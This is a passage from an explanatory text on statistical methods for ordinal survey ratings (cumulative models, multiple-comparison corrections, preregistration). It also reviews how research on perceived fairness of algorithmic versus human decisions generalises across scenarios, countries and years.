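The Kruskal–Wallis test extends this to three or more groups. It ranks all the ratings together and compares the groups' average ranks. Both tests compare medians only if the groups' answers have the same distribution apart from a shift, although researchers often describe them as tests of medians.

Rank tests can mislead for the same reason as means. Schnuerch and colleagues give an invented example in which 100 first-year Marines and 100 students report how often they feel sad. 40% of the Marines answer "never" and 30% "always", compared with 5% and 20% of the students. A t-test and a rank test both indicate that students are sad more often, and neither shows that more Marines are always sad. Schnuerch and colleagues recommend first testing whether one group's cumulative shares are higher at every point. They argue that a single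 number describes the difference fairly only if this is the case.

Some rank tests also assume equal steps, though this is not obvious. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two ratings by the same person, subtracts one rating from the other and then ranks the differences. It therefore treats a move from 1 to 3 as larger than a move from 4 to 5, but ordinal answers don't show which move is larger. The Friedman test avoids this by ranking each person's ratings separately.

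Syiem and Velloso looked at 94 papers from the 2024 meeting of CHI, the leading research conference on how people use computers, where Binns and colleagues had published their study six years earlier. Of the 527 tests these papers ran on ordinal data, 319 assumed equal steps between values. Nearly half of those were signed-rank tests or other methods that don't assume a bell curve, and some researchers may have chosen them because they thought these methods suited ordinal data.

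Another option is to compare the share of people who agree. This is easy to explain but loses information, because it counts "strongly disagree" and "neither" as the same answer. Selman (2025), in *Evaluating the performance of Bayesian cumulative logistic models in randomised controlled trials*, cites simulations in which analysing all the categories gave substantially more statistical power than grouping them into two.

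### The cumulative model

The cumulative model keeps all the categories and estimates the distances between them from the data. It assumes an underlying opinion with cut-off points, or thresholds, like those in the false-alarm example. If Y is the answer, τ<sub>k</sub> the threshold between answers k and k + 1, and η the amount by which a condition shifts opinion, then

P(Y ≤ k) = F(τ<sub>k</sub> − η)

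Here F gives the share of a standard distribution that lies below a given value. The model is called ordered probit if this distribution is normal, and ordered logit if it is the similar logistic distribution.

Suppose 30% of respondents who get no explanation answer 1, another 30% answer 2, and 20%, 15% and 5% answer 3, 4 and 5. The cumulative shares are 30%, 60%, 80% and 95%. On a standard normal distribution, those shares lie below −0.52, 0.25, 0.84 and 1.64, which are the four thresholds. Now suppose an explanation improves opinion by 0.4 standard deviations. The share answering 1 falls to F(−0.52 − 0.4) = F(−0.92), or 18%. The share answering 1 or 2 becomes F(0.25 − 0.4) = F(−0.15), or 44%, so 26% answer 2. The rest follows in the same way:

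| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| With explanation | 18% | 26% | 23% | 22% | 11% |

Statistical software estimates the thresholds and the shift that best fit the observed answers. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) did this with 829 Americans' answers on whether the government should fund stem-cell research. The estimated thresholds were −1.25, −0.64 and 0.57, so the "probably fund" category is about twice as wide as "probably not fund". Religious liberals were 0.31 standard deviations more favourable than moderates, and fundamentalists were 0.24 less favourable.

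The model's main assumption is that a condition shifts opinion by the same amount at every threshold. In the logistic version this is called proportional odds, because the odds of answering above each point on the scale change by the same factor. If an explanation doubles the odds, the share answering 4 or 5 rises from 20% (odds of 0.25) to 33% (odds of 0.5), and the share answering 2 or more rises from 70% to 82%.

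The assumption that a condition shifts answers equally at every threshold can fail. When Bürkner and Vuorre used a related model that allows a different effect at each step, liberals differed from moderates mainly in choosing "definitely fund" over "probably fund". The assumption also fails when an explanation pleases some people and annoys others. Researchers using a model with a single shift could then find no effect, even though answers at both ends had become more common. They can instead let the standard deviation differ between conditions, or let the shift differ between thresholds, though the latter needs care because it can produce negative probabilities in a cumulative model.

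Switching to this model doesn't usually change the results much. Syiem and Velloso reanalysed nine workload ratings from a four-group virtual-reality experiment in which ANOVA had shown no significant differences. Using cumulative models, they found two, for physical demand (p = 0.019) and stress (p = 0.037). But each model compared three groups with a fourth, making 27 comparisons across the nine ratings, and chance alone would produce one or two p-values below 0.05. The two sets of results also aren't quite comparable, because ANOVA had tested all four groups at once. Syiem and Velloso describe the disagreement between the models' intervals for physical demand as minor.

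Bilski, Derrick and colleagues found in *Ordinal Logistic Regression as an alternative analysis strategy* that, when comparing two groups, the logistic version kept its false-alarm rate under control with samples as small as 16 people per group. Lee's conditions were larger, with about 28 people each.

### Twelve ratings by one person

All these methods, in their basic form, treat every rating as independent. Ratings by one person aren't, because some people are harsh about everything. In the between-subjects study by Binns and colleagues, 65 people per style each rated 12 cases, which makes 780 ratings of each statement. If two ratings by the same person correlate at ρ, then *m* ratings per person carry as much information about the group's average as

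total ratings / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3 the divisor is 4.3, and the 780 ratings are worth about 181. An analysis that counts them as 780 people makes the standard error too small by a factor of about 2.1. A test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time then gives one about 34% of the time. Binns and colleagues seem to have avoided this mistake in that study, judging by their degrees of freedom, which are close to the number of people.

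The simplest remedy is to average each person's ratings and analyse one number per person. That is valid when each person sees only one condition, but it treats the ratings as metric and hides differences between cases. A mixed model keeps the individual ratings and adds a term for each respondent and each scenario. In the cumulative version, for respondent *i* and scenario *j*,

P(Y<sub>ij</sub> ≤ k) = F(τ<sub>k</sub> − βx<sub>i</sub> − u<sub>i</sub> − w<sub>j</sub>)

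Here x<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the person got an explanation and 0 otherwise, and β is the effect of the explanation. The term u<sub>i</sub> is how lenient this person is in general, and w<sub>j</sub> is how acceptable this case seems to everyone. The model treats both as random draws and estimates how much they vary, so 12 low ratings from one harsh person count as only weak evidence against an explanation.

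This version still assumes that the explanation helps equally in every scenario. Researchers can let its effect vary by adding another term for each scenario. Suppose the effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 12 scenarios, this variation contributes 0.3 / √12 ≈ 0.09 to the standard error of the average effect, combined with the other noise as a sum of squares. Recruiting more respondents doesn't reduce this contribution. With three or four scenarios, researchers can hardly estimate the variation.

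Effects from different models are also hard to compare directly. In a mixed probit model, β is measured against the variation within one person's ratings. If the variation between people is equally large, an effect of 0.4 is only 0.28 standard deviations of all opinions combined. A mixed model can therefore give a larger β than a simpler model for the same change in answers.

### What to report

The most useful result to publish is the number of people in each condition who chose each answer. These counts take one line per condition and let readers check whether cumulative shares cross, whether answers cluster at the ends of the scale, and whether the spread differs between conditions. Binns and colleagues report F values and a chart of differences between styles, so readers can't work out whether assuming equal steps between answers affected the results.

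An F value or a p-value also doesn't show how large an effect is. For the cumulative-model example above, with 65 people per group, a researcher could report the following:

| Measure | No explanation | With explanation | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share answering 4 or 5 | 20% | 33% | 13 points (−2 to 28) |
| Mean rating | 2.35 | 2.82 | 0.47 (0.04 to 0.89) |

When a random participant who read the explanation is paired with one who didn't, the one who read it gives the higher rating 60% of the time, counting ties as half. The interval for the difference in shares includes zero, while the interval for the difference in means doesn't, which shows that reducing five categories to two loses information. Both intervals are wide enough that the explanation might have a large effect or almost none.

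Researchers should choose their main analysis before they see the answers. Otherwise, they could try five methods and report the one with the p-value they prefer. A second analysis is worth adding when many answers are at one end of the scale, when the spread differs between conditions, or when the main result is an interaction or has a p-value just under 0.05. For most surveys of this kind, a cumulative mixed model with a simple comparison of means alongside it would be enough. If the two disagree, the table of answers will usually show why.

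## Comparing conditions after the overall test

In the ANOVA example with four explanation styles (65 people each, standard deviation of one point), suppose Tomasz's case-based letter has a mean rating of 2.7, the demographic one 2.8, the input influence one 2.9 and the sensitivity one 3.2. The result (p ≈ 0.03) is decent evidence that the styles are not all equal, but it doesn't show which ones differ, because F summarises how much the four averages vary as a set. One style that differs from three equal ones can produce the same F as two high-rated styles and two low-rated ones.

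A bank that has to pick a letter needs to know which letters are better than others, so researchers usually go on to compare the groups in pairs. Four groups make six pairs, and testing each at the usual 5% level creates six opportunities for a false alarm. Penn State's *Tukey Test for Pairwise Mean Comparisons* puts the chance of at least one at 26%, treating the six tests as independent. They aren't fully independent, since each group appears in three of the pairs, and the true figure is about 20%, four times the intended 5%.

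### Tukey's rule

The statistician John Tukey's solution was to hold every pair to one stricter standard. Two means differ significantly if the gap between them exceeds

q × √(error variance / group size)

The error variance is the average variance within the groups. The multiplier q reflects how far apart the highest and lowest of several means tend to fall by chance. If there are no real differences, the widest gap exceeds this limit only 5% of the time, and no other gap can exceed it unless the widest does.

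The value of q rises with the number of groups and falls slightly with the number of people. For five groups, Purdue University's *Critical Values of Studentized Range Distribution(q) for Familywise ALPHA = .05* gives 3.93 at 100 degrees of freedom. With 65 people in each of the five groups, q is about 3.88. The gap between two group means must then reach 3.88 × √(1/65), or about 0.48 standard deviations, compared with about 0.35 for one uncorrected comparison.

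For the four groups who read Tomasz's letters, the corrected threshold for a significant difference is 0.45 points. The sensitivity group scored 0.5 points higher than the case-based group, so that difference is significant. Its 0.4-point lead over the demographic group is not, although it would have been without the correction.

Researchers call such comparisons post-hoc tests and often run them only if the ANOVA is significant. Lane, in *The Tukey HSD is not a Post Hoc Test*, notes that Tukey's test controls false alarms without an ANOVA, and that either can be significant when the other isn't. If the four letters had scored 2.7, 2.7, 3.1 and 3.1, the ANOVA would be significant (p ≈ 0.02), but no gap would reach the 0.45 that Tukey's test requires. With scores of 2.70, 2.94, 2.94 and 3.17, the widest gap would exceed 0.45, but the ANOVA would not be significant (p ≈ 0.07). Lane also warns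 that researchers who look at the means first and then choose Tukey's test over another correction no longer fully control the error rate.

### Holm's correction

Tukey's rule covers every pair of means and nothing else. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, describes a correction that works with any set of p-values, whichever tests produced them. The older Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests and holds every result to that threshold. Holm's method applies the Bonferroni threshold only to the smallest p-value. If that passes, the next smallest faces 5% divided by one test fewer, and so on until one fails. For Tomasz's letters:

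| Pair | Gap | Uncorrected p-value | Holm's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and case-based | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0083 |
| Sensitivity and demographic | 0.4 | 0.023 | 0.0100 |
| Sensitivity and input influence | 0.3 | 0.09 | Not reached |
| Input influence and case-based | 0.2 | 0.26 | Not reached |
| Input influence and demographic | 0.1 | 0.57 | Not reached |
| Demographic and case-based | 0.1 | 0.57 | Not reached |

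Only the top pair passes, as with Tukey's rule. Holm's method detects every difference that Bonferroni's does and sometimes quite a few more, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni's for testing any more. In Holm's example of ten tests, four effects are very large, two are moderate and four are zero. The chance of detecting both moderate effects is 44% with Bonferroni's method and 57% with Holm's.

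Holm's method also suits a within-subjects design, where each person rates all four letters. The ordinary Tukey test assumes independent answers, but four ratings by the same person are not independent. Researchers can instead run a paired test for each of the six pairs of letters and correct the p-values with Holm's method.

### When the spread differs, or the analysis uses ranks

Tukey's rule uses one error variance for all pairs. That causes trouble if one letter divides its readers. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4 for that letter and 0.8 for the other three. Tukey's limit is then 0.45 for every pair. The Games–Howell test uses only the variances of the two groups it compares:

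gap > q × √((variance<sub>1</sub> / n<sub>1</sub> + variance<sub>2</sub> / n<sub>2</sub>) / 2)

It also adjusts the degrees of freedom. The limit becomes 0.37 between two of the uncontroversial letters and 0.52 between one of them and the divisive letter, so Tukey's rule was too strict for the first comparison and too lenient for the second.

*An Updated Recommendation for Multiple Comparisons* tested the 18 procedures in the statistics program SPSS on simulated data. Only the four designed for unequal variances and group sizes controlled false alarms throughout, and Games–Howell was slightly more powerful than the other three. Juarros-Basterretxea, Aonso-Diego and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Tests in One-Way ANOVA*, found that Games–Howell produced more false alarms than Tamhane's T2 and Dunnett's T3. But their simulated groups had standard deviations of 1, 5 and 10, and groups rating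 on a scale from 1 to 5 will hardly ever differ that much in spread. With equal spread and 65 people per group, Games–Howell performs almost as well as Tukey, so it is a sensible default.

Researchers who used the Kruskal–Wallis test usually follow it with Dunn's test, which divides the difference between two groups' average ranks by its standard error, adjusted for ties. The adjustment matters here because hundreds of answers share only five values. Dunn's test doesn't by itself account for the number of pairs compared, so it needs Holm's correction or a similar one.

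Dinno (2015), in *Nonparametric pairwise multiple comparisons in independent groups using Dunn's test*, recommends Dunn's test because it keeps the ranks from the overall test, whereas a separate Mann–Whitney test for each pair would rank the answers afresh. But keeping the ranks means that adding a third letter can reverse the order of the other two. In the earlier example, one letter gets 40% ones and 60% fours, and the other gets only threes. With 65 readers per letter, a Mann–Whitney test favours the divisive letter (p ≈ 0.03). If a third letter that everyone rates 2 is added, Dunn's test puts the letter with only threes ahead of the divisive one (p ≈ 0.17 before correction), although the ratings of both are unchanged.

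*Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) describes the same problem in a related test for comparing algorithms. Two algorithms with p = 1 in a direct comparison became significantly different after three others were added to the analysis. Dunn's test is reasonable for describing how a set of letters ranks overall. Separate Mann–Whitney tests with Holm's correction are safer for a claim about two particular letters, because adding another letter can't change the direction of the result.

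### Contrasts planned in advance

Researchers often have a better question than "which pairs differ?" Given the objections that Binns and colleagues heard in their lab study, a researcher could predict that letters about Tomasz's own details (input influence and sensitivity) would do better than letters about other people (case-based and demographic). A planned contrast tests exactly that:

(2.9 + 3.2) / 2 − (2.7 + 2.8) / 2 = 0.30

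Each side of the contrast is now a mean over 130 people, so a difference of only 0.24 points is needed for significance, and the observed difference of 0.30 is significant (p ≈ 0.02). If the researcher thought of this grouping only after seeing the means, the appropriate standard would be Scheffé's test, which allows for every possible contrast. It requires a difference of at least 0.35 points, so the observed difference would not be significant.

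A significant contrast doesn't show that the grouping explains all the variation between the groups. To check whether it does, some researchers test the variation that the contrast leaves unexplained, and take a non-significant result to mean that none remains. Richter (2015) advises against this, partly because doing so treats a lack of significance as evidence of no effect and ignores sample size.

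Deciding early which comparison matters most can also remove the need for a correction. In *Comparing three groups*, Goeman and Solari (2020) argue that the choice of method should depend on which comparisons are primary and which are secondary. In the design with no explanation, a placebic one and a real one, a researcher who cares mainly about content can test real against placebic at the full 5% level and, only if that result is significant, test the other two pairs without correction. No correction is needed because, if real and placebic explanations truly differ, at most one of them can have the same effect as no explanation, so at most one false positive is possible.

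| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Every pair matters, separate groups, similar spread | Tukey |
| The same, but spread or group sizes differ | Games–Howell |
| Follow-up to a Kruskal–Wallis test | Dunn, with Holm's correction |
| A selected set of tests, or several ratings per person | Holm |
| One or two specific predictions made beforehand | Planned contrasts |

### Twenty tests in one survey

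All these corrections apply within one question about one kind of decision, and most surveys ask several. If the 20 possible overall tests in the between-subjects study by Binns and colleagues (five statements in four contexts) were independent and explanation style had no effect on anything, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.64

Tukey's test does nothing about this, because it starts afresh for each statement and context.

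The 64% chance of at least one false alarm is only an illustration, because the same people rated all five statements in all four contexts and their answers were correlated. False alarms in correlated tests tend to occur together, so the actual chance is lower. It probably isn't much lower, because F values are less strongly correlated than the ratings used to calculate them. If there are no real effects, two statements whose ratings correlate at 0.69 give F values that correlate at only about 0.48.

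Holm's correction is valid however the tests are correlated. Over 20 tests, the result for appropriate factors (p = 0.001) is below its threshold of 0.0025, but the result for how fair the loan process seemed (p = 0.046) is far above its threshold of 0.0026. The loan result would still not be significant if only the four tests of fair process were counted, because the threshold would be 0.0125. In the within-subjects study, with ten possible tests, four of the five significant results that Binns and colleagues report in full would remain significant even under Bonferroni's correction. The fifth, for appropriate factors in loans (p = 0.02), would remain significant under Holm's only if all four results they don't report had smaller p-values.

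How many tests to count is partly a judgement. A workable rule is to count every test the researchers would have presented as support for the same claim. Correcting for all of them can be too cautious in exploratory work, where a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary follow-up study. For such work, *Weighted k-Sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramer-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests for Assessing Covariate Balance* (2026) recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results rather than the chance of having any.

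### Naming the main outcome beforehand

Binns and colleagues tested whether "different explanation styles result in differences in perceived levels of justice", and any of their 20 tests could have supported that. If they had named the fairness of the loan process as their primary outcome before collecting data, the other 19 tests would have been secondary. The p-value of 0.046 would then have counted as significant without correction, because only one test could have confirmed or refuted the prediction.

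With preregistration, researchers post a dated plan in a public registry before they collect data, so readers can check such a choice by comparing the plan with the published analysis. The plan should name the primary statement and context, the conditions to compare, the test, the correction, the number of respondents and the rules for excluding people. If researchers write only "we will compare perceived fairness between explanations", they leave nearly all of these choices open.

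Researchers who care equally about several statements can average them into one score, if the statements measure one concept, or keep them separate and apply Holm's correction. They can still report interesting results they didn't predict, as long as they label them exploratory. Preregistration doesn't improve the scenario or fix a badly confounded comparison.

### "Not significant" is not "no difference"

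By Tukey's rule, Tomasz's sensitivity letter does significantly better than the case-based one, but neither differs significantly from the input-influence letter. The input-influence letter can't equal both of the others if they differ from each other, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show equality. OnlineStatBook's *All Pairwise Comparisons Among Means* describes the same pattern in an experiment on smiles and leniency. A false smile earned significantly more leniency than a neutral face, and a miserable smile differed significantly from neither. The miserable smile's effect may equal that of one of the others or lie between them, and the data don't show which.

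Binns and colleagues write that the effects of explanations "largely disappeared" when each person saw one explanation style. With 65 people per group, an observed gap of 0.1 standard deviations has a 95% interval from about −0.25 to 0.45, so it is compatible with no effect and with one large enough to matter to a bank.

Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that two explanations are practically the same. They choose the smallest difference that would matter, say 0.3 points, then test whether the true difference is above −0.3 and whether it is below 0.3, each at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between those limits. With 65 people per group and a standard deviation of one point, the interval extends about 0.29 on either side of the estimate, so the test succeeds only if the two averages are almost identical.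 For an 80% chance of success when the explanations are truly equal, the study needs about 190 people per group. Researchers need to set the limit in the study plan, because once they have seen the interval they can always choose a limit that contains it.

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

BF = probability of the data if there is no difference / probability of the data if there is one

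The bottom half of the Bayes factor requires an assumption about how large the difference might be. Suppose two groups of 65 differ by 0.05 points. If the researcher assumed that real differences typically have a size of about 0.3 (a normal distribution around zero with that standard deviation), the factor is 1.9 in favour of no difference, which is hardly any evidence. If the assumed standard deviation was 1 point, the factor is 5.6, because that assumption gives most of the probability to effects much larger than the one observed. Bayes factors can distinguish evidence for no difference from a lack of evidence, but readers need to see the assumption, and preferably the result under two or three others. For a bank that has a definite idea of what difference would matter, the equivalence test is easier to interpret.

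### Significant here, not significant there

Suppose an explanation raises a machine's rating by 0.40 points (p ≈ 0.02) and a human's by 0.25 (p ≈ 0.16), again with 65 people per group. The difference between the two effects is 0.15 points, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.64 (p ≈ 0.55), so there is almost no reason in these data to think the effects differ. Many researchers would nevertheless write that explanations help machines but not humans, because only the first effect is significant. When two identical studies each have an 80% chance of detecting the same real effect, exactly one of them will produce a significant result 32% of the time.

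The remedy is to test the interaction directly, that is, whether the effect of style varies by context. Binns and colleagues report that style affected the perceived fairness of the process "in loans only", and in the within-subjects study they found an effect on deservedness for loans but not for insurance. Neither pattern shows that the effect of style differed between loans and the other contexts. The same people rated cases in every context their study covered, so an interaction test could have compared each person's own answers across contexts.

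## Do results hold across scenarios, countries and years?

An interaction test can show whether the effect of an explanation differs between loans and insurance within one survey. But people who use these surveys usually want to apply the results to a decision, country or year that the survey didn't cover. A bank in Bangladesh considering automating its loans in 2026 can find dozens of studies, but few that resemble its case.

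### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the evidence comes from the US. Of the 39 studies in the 2021 version of the review by Starke and colleagues, 23 took place there, two each in the UK and the Netherlands, and one each in Germany, South Korea and China. Four covered several countries, and five didn't report where their data came from. The published version covers 58 studies, and Starke and colleagues still describe the evidence as almost exclusively Western.

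The studies also cover a narrow range of decisions. Eleven of the 39 were about criminal justice, mainly the risk scores courts use before trial, and seven were about work, especially hiring. A general claim about automated decisions is therefore based heavily on Americans' views of bail algorithms and hiring software.

Fourteen of the studies compared the perceived fairness of humans and machines, and their results conflict. In one, people rated university admissions decisions as fairer when an algorithm made them than when a human committee did. In several others, people considered humans fairer in criminal justice and hiring. Attempts to explain these differences also conflict. Araujo and colleagues found that people in the Netherlands considered machines fairer for high-impact decisions in health and justice, while Nagtegaal found that public employees considered humans fairer for complex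 decisions. Both findings could be right, because high-impact decisions aren't always complex, but some decisions, such as whether to bring criminal charges, are both. The two studies also surveyed different groups of people.

### An average that covers very different results

A meta-analysis averages effect sizes across studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 365 results from 73 samples totalling 24,578 people. Nearly all the results came from experiments in which one group read about a human making a personnel decision and another read about an algorithm making or supporting it.

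The version of this analysis in the thesis by Moritz gives the sizes as correlations between who decides (0 for a human, 1 for an algorithm) and how favourably people react. The average is −0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.16 to −0.09. For two groups of equal size, a correlation *r* corresponds to a difference in standard deviations of

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = −0.26 / 0.99 ≈ −0.26

People rate the algorithm about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than a human. The correlation is −0.16 when the algorithm decides alone and −0.04 when it assists a human, though the smaller one could easily be chance. But assistance has this advantage only in reactions to the decision system. For reactions to the employer, such as how attractive it seems, the correlations are −0.13 for full automation and −0.16 for assistance.

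The average hides a lot of variation. Heterogeneity is the variation that remains between effects after allowing for chance. Here its standard deviation is 0.19 between results from the same study, such as answers to different questions, and 0.13 between studies. If effects follow a bell curve, the true effect for a new question in a new study would usually fall within

−0.13 ± 1.96 × √(0.19² + 0.13²) ≈ −0.58 to +0.32

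This rough calculation gives a very wide range for a new effect, from people rating the machine 1.4 standard deviations below the human to rating it 0.7 above. About three in ten new effects would favour the machine. The confidence interval is much narrower because it covers only the average effect. Another hundred studies would narrow that interval further but would hardly change the range for a new effect.

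Suppose a researcher tests a new hiring scenario on 65 people per group and finds a correlation of +0.10 in the machine's favour. The standard error of that result is about 0.09. A sensible estimate for this scenario combines the new result with the old average, giving the new result a weight of

0.23² / (0.23² + 0.09²) ≈ 0.87

The combined estimate is +0.07. Even a fairly small study of a particular scenario therefore provides much better evidence about it than 53 studies of other scenarios. If the scenario is about a loan, the average of those studies deserves even less weight, because none of them was chosen to represent lending.

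For perceived fairness alone, the average is also −0.13, and the same calculation gives a range from −0.59 to +0.33. Mixing fairness with trust and other reactions therefore doesn't explain why the overall range is wide.

In *For me or against me?*, people found bad news fairer when it came from an AI. The six experiments suggest that people see an AI as unemotional, and its advantage shrank when the researchers pointed out that AI can be biased. In the Austrian job-rejection experiment, however, applicants who got no explanation rated the outcome as fairer when a human had rejected them. Whether people find the AI or the human fairer must therefore depend on more than whether the news is bad.

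Moritz tested several possible reasons for the variation. The averages for job interviews (−0.17), screening applicants (−0.15) and career development (−0.18) are nearly the same, but all three are personnel decisions and may be too alike to show the effect of context. Whether studies wrote "AI", "algorithm" or "automation" made no significant difference. The term did matter in the experiment by Langer and colleagues, which is better evidence on wording because respondents read otherwise identical scenarios. Studies in a meta-analysis differ in many ways at once, which can easily hide the effect of a word.

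### Several decisions in one survey

A survey that covers several kinds of decision avoids some of this, because the sample, the questions and the year are the same throughout. Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022), in *Humans versus machines*, used a sample that represents Germany unusually well. The panel had recruited its members at random, in person or by post, and lent a computer to those who had none. In July 2021, 3,930 of them rated one scenario each about banking, employment, early release from prison and support for the unemployed. The scenarios also varied who decided:

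- an employee, using information from a computer program
- an employee, after the program had made a recommendation
- the program alone

On average, people rated full automation as less fair than the other two arrangements, which they rated about equally fair. The penalty for full automation was smallest in banking and especially large in employment and prison decisions. A direct test supported this difference between contexts, since a model that let the penalty vary between them fitted the answers considerably better than one that kept it constant.

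Kern and colleagues' study doesn't show why judgements differed between contexts. They suspect that people want a human to decide when more is at stake, but they didn't ask respondents how serious each decision seemed. The contexts also differ in who is affected and whether a company or a public body decides. A follow-up could vary the stakes within one context, for instance by comparing a €500 loan with a mortgage.

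The contexts in the American survey by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach differ in another way. Its 1,598 MTurk workers rated how fair a procedure was from 1 to 7:

| Scenario | Human decides | Algorithm decides | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding where to send police | 4.51 | 4.50 | 0.01 |
| Choosing where refugees should live | 5.00 | 4.71 | 0.29 |
| Admitting pupils to a school | 5.15 | 4.70 | 0.45 |

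The algorithm's ratings barely change between scenarios. The gap between human and algorithm ratings changes mainly because people rate a police officer lower than an immigration officer or a school board. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that police violence, such as the murder of George Floyd, has reduced trust in officers. If so, the missing gap in policing reflects attitudes to American police more than attitudes to algorithms, and a gap might appear in a country that trusts its police more. The school board's high rating may be partly due to its being a group, since the other two human decision-makers are individuals.

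In all three scenarios, people gave the highest ratings, from 5.02 to 5.29, to a human who always did a full analysis alongside the algorithm's. This result was more stable than the gap between humans and machines. But this arrangement saves no work, since the human still analyses every case.

### The effect of an explanation varies too

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) reports a survey in which 4,250 Germans rated letters from public authorities about moving an asylum seeker, allocating a daycare place and admitting a student to a master's course. Each person rated all three cases, and the kind of explanation and the kind of decision-maker stayed the same across them. When the letters gave no reasons, the automated decision scored at least 0.49 points lower than the human one in every case, on a 7-point scale. Reasons specific to the case reduced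 the gap to between 0.06 and 0.36 points.

When the letter stated the cause of the decision, a gap of 0.18 points remained for the asylum seeker, with a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.43. Henning and Langenbach describe the gap as effectively closed for both the student and the asylum seeker because it was no longer statistically significant, but this overstates the result for the asylum seeker.

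Which explanation worked best also depended on the case. One kind of letter stated the cause of the decision, and another stated what would have led to a different result, like the sensitivity style in Tomasz's letters. These are the gains over a letter without reasons, averaged over human and automated decisions:

| Case | Stating the cause | Stating what would have changed the result |
|---|---|---|
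| Moving an asylum seeker | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Allocating a daycare place | 1.46 | 1.06 |
| Admitting a student | 0.96 | 0.90 |

One style's lead over the other changes by 0.57 points between the first two rows, which is far too much to be chance. The wording of the daycare letters may explain the change. One letter told the mother that the centres she had chosen were full, while the other said she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away. The second may sound like a reproach to someone who wants daycare within walking distance.

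### Context, wording, measure or sample

Both of these studies from the Max Planck Institute include a case about refugees, so it is tempting to compare them directly:

| | American survey | German survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | MTurk workers | Commercial panel with quotas for age, gender and education |
| Decision | Which place would give a refugee the best chance of work | Whether an asylum seeker may move closer to his sister |
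| What respondents read | A description of the procedure, without a result | A letter giving the result |
| What they rated | Fairness of the procedure | Fairness of the outcome and of the treatment, averaged |
| Human rating minus machine rating | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The similar gaps could mean that the result is robust or that several differences cancelled out. For example, Germans may mind automation more than Americans do, but the reasons given in the German letters may have made it less objectionable. Researchers could separate the effect of country from that of the text by testing both versions in both countries with the same rating questions.

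The choice between closely related questions may matter least here. In the survey by Kern and colleagues, ratings of fairness and acceptability had a rank correlation of 0.91, and in the German letters study ratings of outcome and treatment correlated at 0.88. Swapping one question for the other would probably change little, although the correlations may be high partly because respondents answered both without much thought. More distant concepts give different results. In the meta-analysis, the average correlation was −0.13 for fairness and −0.21 for interactional justice, which there includes the information people receive.

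Differences between groups of respondents don't always hold across studies. Older people gave lower fairness ratings than younger people in the American survey, but higher ratings in two of the three German letter cases. Women gave lower ratings than men in both studies, but in the German study they also gave lower ratings to letters written by humans, so the difference isn't evidence that women particularly dislike machines.

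### Comparing countries

In *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?*, Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues (2024) surveyed 17,000 people in 16 OECD countries. Respondents saw eight reasons for governments to use algorithms, such as saving money or avoiding officials' biases. Overall, 55.6% accepted more than half of the reasons, with national shares ranging from 44.3% in France to 67.2% in Italy. France was also the most sceptical of six European countries in an earlier survey that Sidhu and colleagues describe.

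Individual characteristics, including age, education, gender and income, explained most of the variation between countries. This suggests that nationality matters less than it appears to from the raw percentages. But all 16 countries are OECD members, and someone can agree with a reason for using algorithms and still find a particular refusal unfair. Agreement bias may also be stronger in some countries than in others.

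The meta-analysis provides weak evidence of larger differences between countries. For reactions to the employer, Moritz found average correlations of −0.21 in the US, −0.14 in Germany and +0.13 in India. These correlations differ significantly, but the Indian figure is too imprecise to show that people there prefer algorithms (p = 0.276). For all reactions combined, the countries did not differ significantly.

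Research outside the usual countries is growing. Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025) used scenarios to survey university students in Bangladesh for *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*. Orbán and Stefkovics (2025) ran an experiment with 2,100 people in Hungary for *Trust in artificial intelligence*. Surveys in one country can show what people there think, but differences between Bangladeshi students and American MTurk workers could come from age, education or the wording of the survey as well as nationality.

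A survey of many countries may have too few participants in each to give precise national results. *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (2025) covered 20 countries with 1,921 participants, or about 96 per country. With samples of that size, a comparison of two countries has 80% power only if their average ratings differ by at least about 0.4 standard deviations. Comparing the gap between ratings of human and machine decisions, rather than the ratings themselves, would largely cancel out national differences in agreement bias, but it requires even more participants.

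### Whether older results still apply

Kern and colleagues ran their survey more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and Lee ran one several years earlier. Since then AI has become much more common at work. Moritz cites a McKinsey survey in which the share of companies using AI for at least one business function rose from 55% in 2023 to 78% in 2025. The meta-analysis averages together studies published from 2010 to March 2025. Moritz checked for differences by age, gender, design and country, but reports no check by year. The average is best read as describing the years before AI became an everyday tool.

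It's unclear which way opinions have moved. People who use AI every day may find automated decisions more normal, or they may have seen enough mistakes to trust them less. No published series of fairness ratings for the same automated decisions seems to run through 2025 and 2026. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) mentions several projects that track general opinion on AI over time, and one of them could add a few fixed scenarios at little extra cost.

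Gerdon's *Challenges of Data-Driven Technologies for Social Inequality and Privacy* (2024) provides a model for repeating scenario surveys over time. People in Germany, Spain and the UK rated scenarios about the use of personal data in December 2022 and May 2023, and 1,110 of them took part both times. Following the same people takes far fewer respondents than recruiting new ones for each wave.

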